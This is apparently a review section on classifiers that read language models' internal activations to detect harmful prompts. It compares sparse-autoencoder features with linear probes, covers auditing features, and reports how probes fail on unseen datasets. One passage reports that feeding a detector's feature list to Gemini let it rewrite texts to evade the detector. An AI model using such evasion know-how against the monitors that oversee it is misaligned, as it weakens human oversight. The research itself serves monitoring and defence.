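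### Evidence against them

Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder features on 113 classification datasets. The tasks ranged from recognising grammatical sentences to picking out front-page headlines, and few concerned harm. The researchers mostly used the last token's activations at layer 20 of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They compared the sparse features with five methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after principal component analysis, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network.

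Their main test simulates a developer who tries several classifiers and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They measured that classifier's AUROC on separate test data, then repeated the process with sparse-feature classifiers among the options. If sparse features are useful, adding this option should raise the average test AUROC.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of sparse features |
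|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced examples | Slightly lower average AUROC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with altered test examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

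Adding another classifier to choose from can lower the test score, because a classifier sometimes scores best on validation data by chance. In the standard condition, the developer's procedure chose sparse features for 14 of the 113 datasets, and on average these choices did not improve the score. Validation data would have been misleading for label noise and distribution shift, so the researchers directly compared logistic regression on raw activations with one sparse-feature classifier.

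Sparse features can fail when the data shifts. In one example, a single sparse feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it was not active on the French phrase at all. The researchers also tried removing features that looked irrelevant to the task. On two datasets this raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.02 and 0.05, much less than the shift had lowered it. The AUROC therefore fell mainly because relevant features stopped activating, and less because the classifier relied on irrelevant ones.

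Smith and colleagues ran the most relevant test for harm, although it covers only prompts. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts to detect harmful intent, using the instruction-following version of the same Gemma model. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained a harmful request within a harmless task, such as counting the request's words. For the shifted test, they used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks.

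A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on shifted ones. A classifier with a single sparse feature could not fit even the training prompts. Classifiers with about 20 sparse features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on shifted ones. The researchers had expected the sparse classifiers to generalize better than the linear probe, since a classifier with few features should have less opportunity to learn misleading patterns.

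Two weaknesses in the test put sparse features at a disadvantage. The linear probe was so close to perfect that sparse features could at best have matched it. The researchers had also used sparse features to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as question marks that appeared only in the harmless set. Without that cleaning, the linear probe would probably have learned some of these differences and done worse on the shifted prompts.

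### Asking the model a question before probing

Tillman and Mossing compared sparse features with a method they call prompted probing. They add a yes-or-no question to the end of the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and a linear probe reads the activations at the last token, where the model is about to answer. One of Cunningham and colleagues' designs also uses a linear probe on the activations after an added question.

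Tillman and Mossing also tested the model's answer directly, by subtracting the model's score for "No" from its score for "Yes". This method needs no labels. For the sparse-feature classifier, they took each feature's highest value across a text's tokens and selected the 1,000 features that differed most between the classes.

The main tests used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence. Some were single prompts and others were conversations that included the model's replies. The researchers also tested how well classifiers could tell whether GPT-4o's answers to factual questions were correct and whether film reviews were positive.

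Prompted probing, which adds a question to the input, was generally the best method when there were few labels. Sparse features did about as well when there were many, and both methods then beat the usual last-token probe. The model's own yes-or-no answer was a strong baseline, but all the trained probes were much better at detecting incorrect factual answers. Combining sparse features with the added question helped little further.

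Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing for developers who can use more computation each time they classify a text, and sparse features for those who can only do the extra computation in advance, by training an autoencoder. Prompted probing was also safer under distribution shift. It matched or beat the usual probe in all four comparisons, while sparse features did worse than the usual probe in two of them, when the researchers trained on English and tested on other languages.

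A sparse-feature classifier takes little compute only if it can skip most of the autoencoder. Computing all 512,000 feature scores from 4,096 activations takes about 4 billion arithmetic operations per token, half as many as running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. An autoencoder that keeps only the 64 largest scores must compute all of them to find those 64. Tillman and Mossing replaced this rule with a fixed threshold after training, so that each feature depends only on its own score. The classifier can then compute just the 1,000 selected features, which takes about 8 million operations per token. This is still very little compute, though a thousand times as much as a linear probe on one layer.

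The recommendation does not cover fine-tuned classifiers. Tillman and Mossing mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different, larger set of data, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods, but they did not include it in the experiments.

### Pooling explains much of the disagreement

A classifier can combine the tokens of a long text either before or after it applies its weights. It can take the highest value of each feature across tokens and then apply the weights, which gives w·max_t(x_t). Or it can score each token and then combine the scores, as in max_t(w·x_t).

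With raw activations, it matters whether the classifier scores each token separately or first takes the highest value of each activation across tokens. Suppose two tokens have the activations (5, −5) and (−5, 5), and the classifier's weights are (1, 1). Each token scores 0. Taking the highest values first gives (5, 5), which scores 10 even though neither token has those activations. This is less of a problem for sparse features, because most are zero on most tokens. The highest value of a sparse feature at least shows whether that feature was active anywhere in the text.

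Both Kantamneni and colleagues and Tillman and Mossing found that taking the maximum first helped sparse features but not raw activations. A comparison that treats both kinds of feature this way therefore favours the sparse ones. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest this as one reason why Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for sparse features in a classifier of bioweapons prompts. For a fairer comparison, they gave the raw activations an attention probe, which scores each token and then takes a weighted average. The share of datasets on which sparse features won changed as follows:

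| Sparse features | Raw activations | Datasets won by sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and attention probe | 8.7% |

So most of the apparent advantage came from reading more tokens. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which discusses these experiments, calls the results "substantially more negative" than those in a post the researchers had published a few months earlier.

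The positive results of Gallifant and colleagues and of Tillman and Mossing come from comparisons like the one in the second row. Both studies compared sparse features from the whole text with raw activations from the last token. Tillman and Mossing also tried averaging the raw activations, after scaling each token's vector to the same length, but this made the probe worse. They did not try an attention probe or a moving average of token scores.

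The same gap affects their result for prompted probing. They suggest that the added question makes the model gather relevant information from the whole text at the last token. If so, a probe that combines token scores might get a similar benefit without the question. Cunningham and colleagues' probe with an added question did no better than a moving average of token scores and took about 30 times as much computation. A developer with limited computation should therefore try a better way of combining token scores before training an autoencoder.

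Pooling does not explain Google DeepMind's result. Smith and colleagues found that taking the maximum over all tokens was only slightly better than reading the marker that ends the user's turn. They suspect that the model had already gathered the evidence of harmful intent at that marker. Similarly, Tillman and Mossing found that the last token of film reviews contained most of the signal, and that taking the maximum over all tokens made the sparse-feature classifier worse.

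### What the autoencoder leaves out

The text used to train an autoencoder affects which features it learns. The original Gemma Scope autoencoders for the instruction-following model learned from pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without any answers from the model. Smith and colleagues suspected that these autoencoders lacked features specific to chat, so they trained them further on real conversations. This closed about half the gap between sparse features and the linear probe. Training new autoencoders on conversations alone worked about as well. Tillman and Mossing also trained their autoencoder on 7.7 billion tokens of chat data, which may have contributed to their better results.

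To test whether the rest of the gap came from lost information, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations x̂ instead of the original x. This probe could use everything the sparse features preserved, without having to select a few of them.

| Autoencoder | AUROC lost on familiar prompts | AUROC lost on shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on conversations | 0.002 | 0.039 |

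The reconstruction preserved almost all the information the probe used on familiar prompts, but on shifted prompts it lost enough to lower the AUROC from 0.999 to about 0.95 or 0.96. A test set of only familiar prompts would not have shown this loss.

Lost information may not be the only cause. Smith and colleagues point out that even in a perfect autoencoder, harmful intent may not correspond to a small number of features. What counts as harmful depends partly on annotators' values, and a linear probe can combine thousands of weak signals to match their judgement. Misleading patterns may also have sparse features, in which case limiting a classifier to a few features does not protect against them.

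Sparse features can change even when the meaning of a prompt does not. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered 1,000 prompts and measured how the features of 27 autoencoders changed. In all 27, adding irrelevant context or wrapping the prompt in a different format changed the features more than small edits to words or punctuation did. Mei and Ma also examined two linear classifiers that detect harmful prompts from sparse features. When each feature's change was weighted by its effect on the classifier's score, about 20 features accounted for 43% of the total change in one classifier and 56% in the other. These changes could make a classifier on sparse features unreliable, but they did not test whether raw activations are more stable.

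Reconstruction scores can also hide a large loss. In many language models, a few activations reach enormous values on certain tokens, often the first one in a text. Delisle and Tan found that these values can put up to 99.9% of all the variation in a layer along a single direction. If w is that direction's share of the variation, the total unexplained share is

U_total = w·U_main + (1 − w)·U_rest

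where U_main is the share that the autoencoder fails to explain along the dominant direction and U_rest is the share it fails to explain everywhere else. Their autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term was close to zero. It left 33% of the remaining variation unexplained. But 1 − w was only about 0.0011, so U_total was about 0.0004, and the autoencoder seemed to explain 99.96% of the variation.

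Very large activations also made the features unstable. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the language model's predictions got worse without them. Of the top 50, an average of 47 had no close match when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The autoencoder can rebuild the dominant direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run produces a different one.

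Their remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred between runs. In the worst-affected model, the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction fell by a third.

The repair made little difference to classifiers. Delisle and Tan trained them on 20 sparse features for four tasks, including sentiment and news topics, and average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for every language model. They also checked published autoencoders. The Qwen-Scope autoencoders seemed badly affected until they excluded extreme activations, as Qwen-Scope's developers had done during training. In Gemma Scope, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was only 2% to 5% higher than the total unexplained share. Very large activations therefore probably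 do not explain the poor results that Kantamneni, Smith and their colleagues obtained with Gemma Scope.

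## Can a person audit a classifier built on learned features?

A person can audit a classifier built on learned features only to the extent that the features are named accurately. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used readable features to discover that a classifier of prompts about bioweapons treated academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness. They had learned much less from inspecting the weights of an ordinary probe. But features learned without labels have no names, so a language model usually guesses the names. In an informal check in 2026, about half of the guesses were too broad.

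### What an audit has to deliver

An audit is an examination that lets a person answer three questions about a classifier:

- Which evidence in the text produced this verdict?
- What does the classifier rely on in general?
- Does the result change when the classifier can no longer use a particular feature?

A user whose harmless question was blocked will want to know why the classifier blocked it. Before deploying the classifier, a developer needs to know which features it relies on across many texts. An auditor can test either explanation by removing a feature and measuring how the scores change. This test is needed because a feature may be active in most flagged texts and still have little effect on their scores.

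The table shows how a linear classifier with three named features might score a made-up prompt.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a dangerous pathogen | 1.5 | 2.0 | +3.0 |
| Asks for a method | 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Specifies academic formatting | 1.2 | −3.0 | −3.6 |
| Constant | | | −1.0 |

The total is −0.8, which the sigmoid turns into a 31% probability of harm. Without the formatting feature, the total is 2.8 and the probability is 94%.

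This answer is exact, but it describes only the formula. An auditor can also retrain the classifier without the feature to see whether other features can take its place, or rewrite the prompt without the formatting to see whether the formatting itself matters. If the feature also responds to something its name doesn't cover, setting it to zero and rewriting the prompt will give different results.

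### Why a simple formula is not enough

This arithmetic works for every linear probe, but the probe's inputs are unnamed. A probe that reads 46 layers of 4,096 activations has 188,416 weights. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites research showing that people can handle about five to nine items at once.

A single weight means little, because rotating the activations, as Grinsztajn and colleagues did with tabular data, can change every weight without changing any verdict. Having fewer weights would therefore not solve the problem either.

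Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) made the classifier about as simple as possible in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. They found the direction in each layer that best separated 250 safe prompts from 250 unsafe ones, chose the layer with the clearest separation, and trained a linear probe on that layer. They report F1 scores above 0.90 on prompts about finance, regulation and law, and in the low to mid 0.70s for toxicity. They also report evidence that the direction affects how the model represents safety. But an auditor can't tell from the direction which properties of a prompt make it score as unsafe.

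A probe that scores every token can at least show where in a text the score rises, but the highest score may fall on a harmless word that comes after the actual evidence.

Researchers have also tried to explain a trained probe by tracing its score to sparse features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that a few features explained a substantial part of a toxicity probe's score, and that two features in the first layer carried most of this signal. The first layer combines little information across words, so that probe may depend largely on individual words. The same approach only partly recovered a sentiment probe, and the presence of sparse features did not capture a reasoning probe's signal.

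### A shortcut in Anthropic's bioweapons classifier

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues instead trained logistic regression on sparse features, so that they could look up what each weight referred to. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. The study covered only prompts, and the classifiers separated harmful from harmless ones related to bioweapons. They used activations from the middle layer of either a small 18-layer model or Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoder for Sonnet had one million features. All the training prompts were synthetic.

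On synthetic test prompts, sparse features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better. Their advantage was clearest on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into other encodings, where their AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. On human-written prompts, though, raw activations from Sonnet did slightly better. Kantamneni and colleagues later suggested that part of the advantage came from how the study combined tokens, so the audit is the more important result.

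Bricken and colleagues read the examples that activated each of the features with the largest weights. One feature with a large negative weight, which counted as evidence of harmlessness, responded to instructions about formatting academic publications. It was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and a strong majority of its activity was on harmless prompts. The classifier had learned a real pattern in its training data that had nothing to do with weapons.

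The researchers then set this feature to zero and retrained the classifier. It did worse on the three synthetic sets where the feature was common, but about as well as before on the human-written prompts. This is good evidence that the correlation was spurious, because a true sign of harmlessness should also help on human-written prompts.

They also found that text of this general kind could change verdicts from harmful to harmless. The classifier trained on raw activations had the same weakness. When the researchers used its largest weights to look for weaknesses instead, what they found had far less effect. Sparse features can therefore help a developer audit a classifier that doesn't use them, provided both learned from the same data.

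The researchers also trained decision trees on the sparse features to make the classifier even easier to read. They chose a depth of five, which allows at most 31 yes-or-no tests, but gave as an example a tree of depth two, which has only three. Each test in the example effectively checks whether one feature is active. One feature responds to mentions of dangerous pathogens, and the other two respond to practical steps in handling them. A person can follow every path through this small tree, but the decision trees were less accurate than logistic regression.

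Some of the evidence also lay outside the readable features, in the residual, which is the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A classifier on the residual alone performed about as well as one on the features. Where the sparse features had trailed raw activations, adding the residual classifier's prediction to them closed the gap. Bricken and colleagues suspect that traces of each feature remain in the residual because their autoencoder shrinks feature values, but they did not test this. An auditor of the combined classifier would find one unnamed input, which might have a large weight.

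### What it costs to name the features

A person can describe a few important features by reading examples, but not a million. Developers therefore give a language model texts in which a feature is active to different degrees and ask it to write a short description. A model then receives only the description and a text, and predicts where in the text the feature is active. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

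In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) described 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. To avoid describing every feature, they first had a language model rewrite risky queries to remove the risky concept while changing as little else as possible. They kept a feature if it was active on more than 20% of the original queries for a concept and if more than 75% of its total activity on the original and rewritten queries was on the originals.

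Scoring the descriptions took a lot of compute because the model had to predict a value for every token. Weng and colleagues split each text into eight segments and asked the model only whether the feature was active in each one. This cut the text the model had to generate by about 55%, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the token-by-token scores.

The quality of the descriptions depended on which model wrote them.

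| Model that wrote the descriptions | Average correlation | Descriptions above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.29 | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.19 | 43% |

Weng and colleagues treat a feature as interpretable if its description scores above 0.2, which is a low threshold for an audit. The score is a correlation, and its square is the share of variation that a linear prediction accounts for. A description at the threshold therefore accounts for 4% of the variation in a feature's activations, and one at DeepSeek-R1's average accounts for about 11%. Some of the shortfall may come from the model that makes the predictions, since a person might use the same description better, but the differences in the table show that the description's wording matters too.

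The features were also vaguer on average when there were more of them. An autoencoder that kept 200 features active per token gave 1,160 safety features with an average correlation of 0.29, while one that kept 20 active gave 366 with an average of 0.37. A developer therefore has to choose between covering more kinds of harm and getting better descriptions. The researchers also acknowledge that most of their evidence is correlational. They changed some features and the model's behaviour changed in the expected direction, but they did not do this systematically.

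### Keeping only features with good descriptions

A classifier that can use every sparse feature may give large weights to features whose descriptions are wrong. A list of its most important features is then a misleading explanation of its decisions. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for this problem and remove all poorly described features before training the classifier. Their classifiers detect whether an AI system wrote a text, not whether the text is harmful.

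To score each description, they had a language model use it to rank 50 documents by how strongly the feature was active. They kept features with a rank correlation of at least 0.7. This threshold is not directly comparable with Safe-SAIL's, because ranking whole documents is a different task from predicting activity within them.

The table gives recall at a 5% false positive rate. COLING and RAID are collections of human and AI-written texts.

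| Classifier | Familiar texts | New texts, COLING | New texts, RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 | 98.9% | 53.2% | 74.9% |
| Grammar and style features | 36.2% | 33.6% | 43.6% |
| Sparse features, public autoencoders | 84.0% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| The same, well-described features only | 75.5% | 61.3% | 78.6% |
| Sparse features, autoencoders trained further on similar texts | 86.8% | 89.1% | 85.5% |
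| The same, well-described features only | 81.4% | 89.2% | 84.4% |

Dugan and colleagues conclude that removing the poorly described features does not substantially reduce performance on new texts. This is true of the classifier with the autoencoders they trained further, but the classifier with the public autoencoders lost 20 points on COLING, so its poorly described features must have contributed much of its accuracy there.

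Both sparse classifiers beat the fine-tuned network on new texts. This may have little to do with sparsity, because they use features from a frozen network, and freezing often helps when new data differ from the training data. Sparse features taken from the fine-tuned network generalised about as badly as the network itself. The study does not include a linear probe on the frozen network's raw activations, which would show whether sparsity or freezing explains the advantage.

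To test the descriptions, the researchers had Gemini rewrite documents to remove one described feature at a time. If the descriptions are right, removing the features with the largest calculated contributions should change the score most. The correlation between calculated contribution and score change was 0.69 to 0.81 on academic peer reviews, but only 0.36 to 0.62 on the more varied COLING texts. When the test used only the public autoencoders and well-described features, the score on COLING moved in the predicted direction for just 60% of features, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

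In another test, Gemini received the full list of active features and was asked three times in a row to remove the signs of AI writing. This changed the verdict on 60% to 100% of AI-written documents. A plain request to make the text sound human changed the verdict on at most 8.7%. The lists therefore seem to include most of what the classifiers use. The result also means that publishing an audit could help people evade the classifier.

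Every trained classifier was almost perfect on peer reviews, and a person could see why by looking at the features. One feature responded to double colons after bold headings. It was active in 11 human documents and more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o. Dugan and colleagues think such a feature is not always a flaw, because a formatting habit that persists across contexts is legitimate evidence of who wrote a text. It is more clearly a flaw in a harm classifier, because formatting doesn't make instructions dangerous.

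Even a description with a perfect score can be incomplete. Suppose a feature responds to the name "Tom" only after the word "Hello", and every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello". The description "the name Tom" would then get a perfect score, even though it leaves out "Hello". When the researchers informally checked some descriptions against simple text patterns, about half matched almost exactly. The rest were too broad to varying degrees.

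### Choosing the concepts first

Another approach is to choose the named concepts before training and allow the classifier to use nothing else. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied this for images. Their models have the form

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g estimates k named concepts from the image x, and f predicts the label ŷ from those estimates alone. For knee X-rays, a model might estimate ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and then predict how severe the arthritis is. Each training image needs labels for the concepts as well as for the final answer.

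A doctor who sees that the model has mistaken a blemish for a bone spur can correct that concept and recompute the prediction. This works because the prediction depends only on the concepts. If it also used the image directly, the blemish might still affect it. In simulations, correcting some concepts substantially improved accuracy.

The bottleneck reduced accuracy little or not at all on the X-rays, where the average error was 0.418 for the best versions and 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, the best version got 19.9% of species wrong, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Its error in estimating the attributes was 3.1%, compared with 9.3% for linear probes on the ordinary network. A search for human concepts in a finished network can therefore fail even when a network could be trained to predict them.

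The best bird model's f and g were trained together, by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept errors. This training can change g's concept scores in ways that help predict the label, so a score called "wing colour" might carry information about something else, especially when λ is small. Koh and colleagues point out that corrections are meaningful only if the model estimates the concepts accurately, and that a test set with the same spurious correlations as the training data can make that accuracy look better than it is.

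### Rules over named elements

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, apply a similar idea to language models, but people write the final step as a logical rule. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* reports that the work was on the programme of Black Hat USA 2026, a computer security conference, and calls it still a research project. It works as follows:

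1. A developer defines small "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, creating content or discussing payment tools. The study uses 23.
2. For each element, GPT-4.1 writes about 300 short examples. The monitored model revises each example while instructed to think about the element, and the system records its activations.
3. A small recurrent network learns to detect the elements from these activations, in segments of five tokens.
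4. The system notes which elements have appeared anywhere in the conversation and checks them against the rules.

The rule for phishing, which means tricking people into revealing information, is

create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information)

When a rule applies, an auditor can see the elements involved and the tokens where each appeared. A developer can change the rule without retraining anything. The design resembles a concept bottleneck model that learns its concepts separately from the label. Because the rule receives only yes or no for each element, the detectors cannot pass extra information through the size of a score. The auditor can read how the rule combines the elements, but not how the system recognises them, because each detector is a neural network on unnamed activations.

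GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 and a false positive rate that rounds to zero when distinguishing whole conversations in nine categories of misuse from harmless conversations on similar subjects. A classifier trained on the categories themselves reached an AUROC of 0.97 with a 7% false positive rate. GPT-4.1 generated both the examples of the elements and the test conversations, so these results may be too favourable. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of ordinary conversations from the public UltraChat collection. This does not fit Rozenfeld and colleagues' claim of minimal false positives on natural conversations.

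The readable rules make some problems easy to find. The rule against election propaganda is "create content AND electoral politics", which would also cover a neutral article about how to vote. But it flagged only 2% of related harmless conversations, so either few of them asked for content or the detectors respond to something narrower than their names suggest. The paper also states the phishing rule inconsistently. Its version in words lists instructions to "grant" something, while its formula lists instructions to "provide" something.

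Another concern is that each training example is labelled positive for one element and negative for all the others. One of the paper's examples of a threat demands payment, so if payment is also an element, that example is labelled as not containing it. The researchers report that the detector still learned to recognise several elements at once, and that 54% of the misuse conversations it detected had tokens with more than one element. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that those detections were correct.

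### Rudin's case and the problem of wrong names

Rudin argues that important decisions should come from models people can read, rather than opaque models explained afterwards. An explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly would itself be a readable model, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. An explanation can also predict the opaque model's output correctly but give the wrong reasons for it.

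Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, which most such tools use, so a model that includes race can approximate the scores of a tool that ignores it.

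Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate. She points to a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, that predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. In her work predicting electrical failures in New York City, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1%, but interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy by more than that. Bricken and colleagues' discovery of the formatting feature shows how an audit could also help correct a harm classifier's data and make it more accurate.

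But Rudin's evidence is strongest for structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as age, which means the same thing whether or not a model uses it. A sparse feature called "dangerous pathogens" is a pattern of activations that a language model has labeled with that phrase. The label is itself an explanation added afterwards, so Rudin's objection to such explanations applies to it. Logistic regression on ten sparse features has a readable last step, but the network that computes those features is still opaque.

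An auditor who checks features individually can miss serious errors. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but stays inactive in some arbitrary cases because another feature activates instead. If a feature for weapons does not activate on one weapon, an auditor who looks only at texts that activate the feature will not notice.

High description scores are also weak evidence that sparse autoencoders recover concepts the model itself uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from language models with random weights can also get scores surprisingly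 close to those from trained models. These results are less damaging to an audit of a classifier, which needs only a true account of when each feature is active. For example, a feature that responds to one word can be described accurately whether or not the autoencoder and language model were trained.

The better choice therefore depends on whether the developer knows the relevant concepts in advance. If the developer can list them and label examples of them, a bottleneck or a set of rules fits Rudin's argument well, because people choose the concepts and can measure how accurately the system detects them. But a fixed list would leave out concepts that nobody expects the classifier to pick up. For example, nobody would have thought to list academic formatting as a concept related to bioweapons. Sparse features are more useful for finding such concepts, even when the developer deploys a different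 classifier.

### Tests for a particular classifier

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a feature's description as a hypothesis and recommends different tests for different claims. The following tests would settle most disputes about a harm classifier.

| Claim | Test | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The description is accurate | Collect new texts with the property and close lookalikes without it, ignoring the feature's values | The feature is silent on many texts with the property, or active on the lookalikes |
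| The property affects the verdict | Rewrite texts to change only that property | The score hardly moves, or other features change just as much |
| The feature is a shortcut | Retrain without it and test on human-written texts from another source | Recall falls there too, at the same false positive rate |
| The listed features explain the verdict | Set all the other inputs to zero, including any residual | Many verdicts change |

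An auditor has to choose the texts without looking at the feature's values, because a sample of texts that activate the feature can show that a description is too narrow but not which cases the feature misses. The lookalikes also have to be close to the described topic. For a feature described as "dangerous pathogens", they should include ordinary questions about vaccines and hospital infections, because almost any description would look precise if the lookalikes were texts about football.

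A developer can also test the whole audit by planting a known shortcut in the training data, such as a phrase that appears mostly in harmless examples, and asking people who don't know about it to find it. Some get the feature descriptions, and others get only the training examples and the classifier's scores. If both groups find the shortcut equally often, the descriptions have not made the classifier easier to audit.

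## Does the classifier still work when the data or the model changes?

A harm classifier usually does worse on text from a source that was missing from its training data. In tests from 2026, a new source reduced probes' performance far more than ordinary typing errors did, while updating the underlying language model barely changed how well probes ranked prompts. The threshold was less reliable than the ranking. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in one collection caught only 19% to 34% in another. Almost all these tests used prompts alone, and they left out very long texts, where the method of combining token scores matters most.

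### Why a random split overstates accuracy

Researchers usually test a classifier by shuffling their labelled examples, training on most of them and testing on the rest. The test examples therefore come from the same datasets as the training examples, and each dataset has its own style. If one dataset contains only harmless business emails and another contains only attacks written as role-play scenarios, a classifier can score almost perfectly by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

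In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as an email so that the model follows them instead of the user. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. Based on the dataset sizes in the paper, a classifier that identified which dataset each prompt came from and gave that dataset's more common label would be right about 90% of the time.

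Linear classifiers can easily identify which dataset a prompt came from. One using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B was correct for 89% of prompts, and one using sparse features was correct for 97%.

### Holding out a whole dataset

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. Fomin trained a linear probe on 16 of the 17 datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

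| Language model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A developer can't use the average drop to predict how a probe will do on a particular new source, because results varied widely between datasets. With Llama, the false positive rate on emails from the energy company Enron was 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it did not. On a dataset called safeguard, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. For injections hidden in the output of software tools, recall was 99% with Llama and 0% with the smallest Qwen model.

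Part of the fall in AUROC may come from scores shifting between probes rather than from worse ranking within each dataset. Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.6 from one probe may mean the same as 0.3 from another. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) ran the same kind of test on 29 datasets. Their attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.918 within the seven datasets that contained both classes, but 0.810 when they pooled the scores.

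Even so, the loss is serious at a strict threshold. A linear probe in that study caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate on a random split. On the seven unseen datasets, it caught 38.9% on average, even though the researchers reset the threshold for each dataset.

*Looking Inside*, an account of the work by Zenity Labs, the security company that employs Fomin, compares the Llama probe with Meta's guard model, Llama Guard, on unseen datasets. The probe caught 71% of jailbreaks, compared with 29% for Llama Guard, but it caught 70% of direct harmful requests, compared with 97% for Llama Guard. The probe also flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 3.0% for Llama Guard, and Zenity Labs concludes that the probe should be one part of a cascade. When asked to judge the prompts itself, Llama caught 85% of direct harmful requests, more than the probe's 70%, which contradicts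 the account's claim that reading Llama's activations works better in every category.

### Varied data helps more than corrections

Fomin tried seven standard corrections, such as giving some datasets more weight in training or removing the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. The best one improved results on unseen datasets by 0.7 points, while removing the directions made them 1.75 points worse. Those directions seem to also carry some of the evidence of harm. Setting 14 dataset-dependent sparse features to zero changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features took their place. Deleting a shortcut like Anthropic's academic-formatting feature may therefore help little.

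There is stronger evidence that more varied training data helps. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on only one malicious dataset and one harmless one. They used representations from the same layer of the same Llama model as Fomin, and the two studies had three unseen test datasets in common.

| Test on an unseen dataset | Wang and colleagues, 2 training datasets | Fomin, 16 training datasets |
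|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, recall | 15% or 42% | 91% |
| HarmBench, recall | 8% or 29% | 43% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions), false positive rate | 6% or 14% | 0.4% |

The two figures in the middle column are for two different choices of malicious training data. The studies also differ in training set size and in how they fitted the classifier, so the variety of sources may not explain the whole gap. The probe trained on more sources did better on all three tests, but it still missed more than half of the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

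The other remedy is to add labelled examples from the new source. McKenzie and colleagues' probe improved with as few as 32 of them.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing does not measure resistance to deliberate evasion. Fomin warns that a classifier whose performance drops only slightly in this test may still be vulnerable to new attacks designed to get past it.

### How typing errors change a probe's score

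Language models usually handle typos well, and David and colleagues tested whether probes do too. They first replaced single letters in 100 harmless prompts with letters from neighbouring keys and compared the activations before and after. In three language models, the activation vector at the mistyped token turned by 43° to 56° on average, while its length stayed about the same. By comparison, the vectors at the ends of two different prompts were about 35° apart.

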